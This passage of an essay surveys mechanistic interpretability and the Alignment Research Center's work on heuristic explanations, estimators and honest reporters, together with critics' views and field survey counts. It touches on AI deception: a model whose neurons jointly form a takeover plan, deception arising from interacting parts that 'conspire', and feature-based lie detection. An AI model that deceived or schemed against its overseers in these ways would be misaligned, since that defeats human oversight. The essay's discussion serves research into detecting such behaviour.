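Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees with that rule. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the example neurons still seem to him to have more than one meaning. Yudkowsky was also sharply sceptical. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought the essay might mark a major moment in scientific history.

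None of the participants is neutral. Goodfire, valued at $1.25 billion in February, sells interpretability tools, and Nanda had recently moved his team away from trying to understand whole networks. Cammarata is revising a view he helped establish, which counts in his favour. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen preliminary, and IBTimes UK reported that a technical paper was still to come.

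Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, was hopeful but warned in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata "may well not be right", or might be right about neurons but wrong about what follows from that. In 2024, Ball had doubted that anyone would ever explain neural networks completely. He recalls that Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, once suggested that much of a network might be unobservable, like dark matter.

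Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes similar optimism in 2023, when interpretability researchers learned to extract readable features from combinations of neurons in a small model. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different sets of features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection. Using the features to detect lies generally worked no better than simpler methods. Cammarata's neurons have not yet passed a similar practical test.

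Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a plan might involve many more than two neurons. Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had made much the same argument in June. He called analysing a model one neuron at a time an extremely bad approach, arguing that a single neuron cannot deceive anyone because deception lies in how the parts interact. ARC's estimators are supposed to break a computation into simple, independent pieces, so that the pieces cannot "conspire".

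Cammarata's result would still help ARC a little if it holds up. Readable neurons would suggest that training produces regular structure, which an automatic search might find more easily than arbitrary structure. Cammarata also argues that explanations constrain one another, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter. If so, ARC's decision to explain everything would be more reasonable than it looks. But ARC's methods must determine how often a network will produce a particular output, and a label such as "V shapes" does not provide that information. Christiano considers the most ambitious kind of interpretability quite similar to ARC's agenda and thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to work.

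### What counts as progress

Further work could settle the factual parts of the disputes about Cammarata's neurons and the resources that explanations require. People also disagree about ARC because they measure its progress against different goals.

Eric Neyman, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2025, said that its conceptual and theoretical work had advanced faster that year than at any time since he first came as an intern in 2022. He said the new goal of beating sampling should be taken seriously because it sets a concrete standard and an estimator that met it would have a clear use. ARC previously had no benchmark for when a method was good enough, so some of the acceleration may come from having a goal that makes progress visible. Neyman's claim is hard to check from outside, but part of it has since received support. He reported a proof sketch for random networks,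 and ARC published a proof for a restricted class of them in 2026.

The problems that Neyman called solved all involved random objects. He named a harder test, estimating the average output of random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at each step. Reusing weights lets such a network run any computer program, so interesting structure can appear in it by chance. He thought a solution might be major progress towards the general case. ARC's public contest in 2026 was still about networks that do not reuse weights.

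Progress has fallen well short of the hopes of 2021, when Christiano saw a good chance of big improvements within a few years. By late 2026 ARC had no training method that reliably produces an honest reporter, no proof that such a method is impossible, and no estimator for a commercial model. It did have theorems, a precise target and an algorithm that beats sampling on some networks. On his website, Christiano now describes ARC's work as developing methods for white-box analysis, which uses a network's internal workings.

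Christiano and Matolcsi could agree on every item in that list and still disagree about its importance. ARC sees an estimator for random networks as a necessary first step. Matolcsi compared the organisation to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with the mathematicians laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks and the conceptual researchers laying the road in New York by discussing how to use explanations that nobody yet had. Other members of the team were less pessimistic about how far apart the two lines of work were.

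Winer points out that the most recent public accounts, including Matolcsi's, appeared before work on the new target sped up. He thinks solving concrete problems has clarified the general plan, and that the clearer plan has led to more solutions. He speaks only for himself, and he tempers this view with his warning about structure in trained networks, where he would regard continued failure on small examples as "a huge red flag". A better estimator for random networks would not address that warning, because estimating random networks requires no advice about structure.

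Hilton prefers to judge the work by a smaller goal. He told Matolcsi that the best case for it was a formal theory of explanations good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, rather than the complete alignment plan or a lucky by-product. He thought such a theory would very probably be useful for something, for the same reason a full human understanding of networks would be. He agreed that even this goal was "incredibly daunting and ambitious", and said ARC should look for concrete points of disagreement and test them.

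Hilton found the smaller goal harder to separate from the larger one than he had hoped, because he came to agree with Matolcsi about empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, he could think of only one application to alignment that might avoid these regularities, and he did not find it especially compelling. In that application, an estimator could calculate how often a model causes a catastrophe, given formal definitions of both the inputs and the catastrophe.

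Matolcsi thought better of the plan's possible by-products than of the plan itself. He saw a decent chance that ARC would come across a useful technique, much as interpretability researchers had come across sparse autoencoders. He also thought people should not judge ARC more harshly because its ambitious plan failed. He argued that most interpretability researchers have no specific path from their work to solving alignment, so they should judge ARC's results by the same standards as their own.

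### How the wider field counts the work

Few people outside ARC have assessed the programme in detail. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is an outsider's account, but its writer visited at Winer's invitation. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is more independent, but its funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also supported ARC in 2022.

Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time on heuristic explanations. It estimates 10 to 50 for unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model, and more than 500 "in some sense" for iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment of a model's outputs that developers already use. ARC listed five full-time researchers in September 2026, which is within the range for heuristic explanations.

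These figures are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and says its reviewers specialise in almost none of the subjects. These limits show in the entry *Heuristic explanations*, which gives "human-legible" alignment methods as the expected result, although Neyman wrote that ARC's explanations might be as incomprehensible to people as the networks themselves. The entry also lists no critiques, even though it includes Matolcsi's posts among the programme's outputs.

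Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues this type of work, and a count of one to ten is consistent with that. But the survey records only where people work, not why, so the count is equally consistent with many researchers having considered the plan and decided that something else was more likely to help.

The count also leaves out most experimental work that grew from ELK's original question. Arb Research puts the 2025 tests of anomaly detectors on quirky models in its category for using AI to solve alignment, and the paper on internal coherence maximization in its category for iterative alignment.
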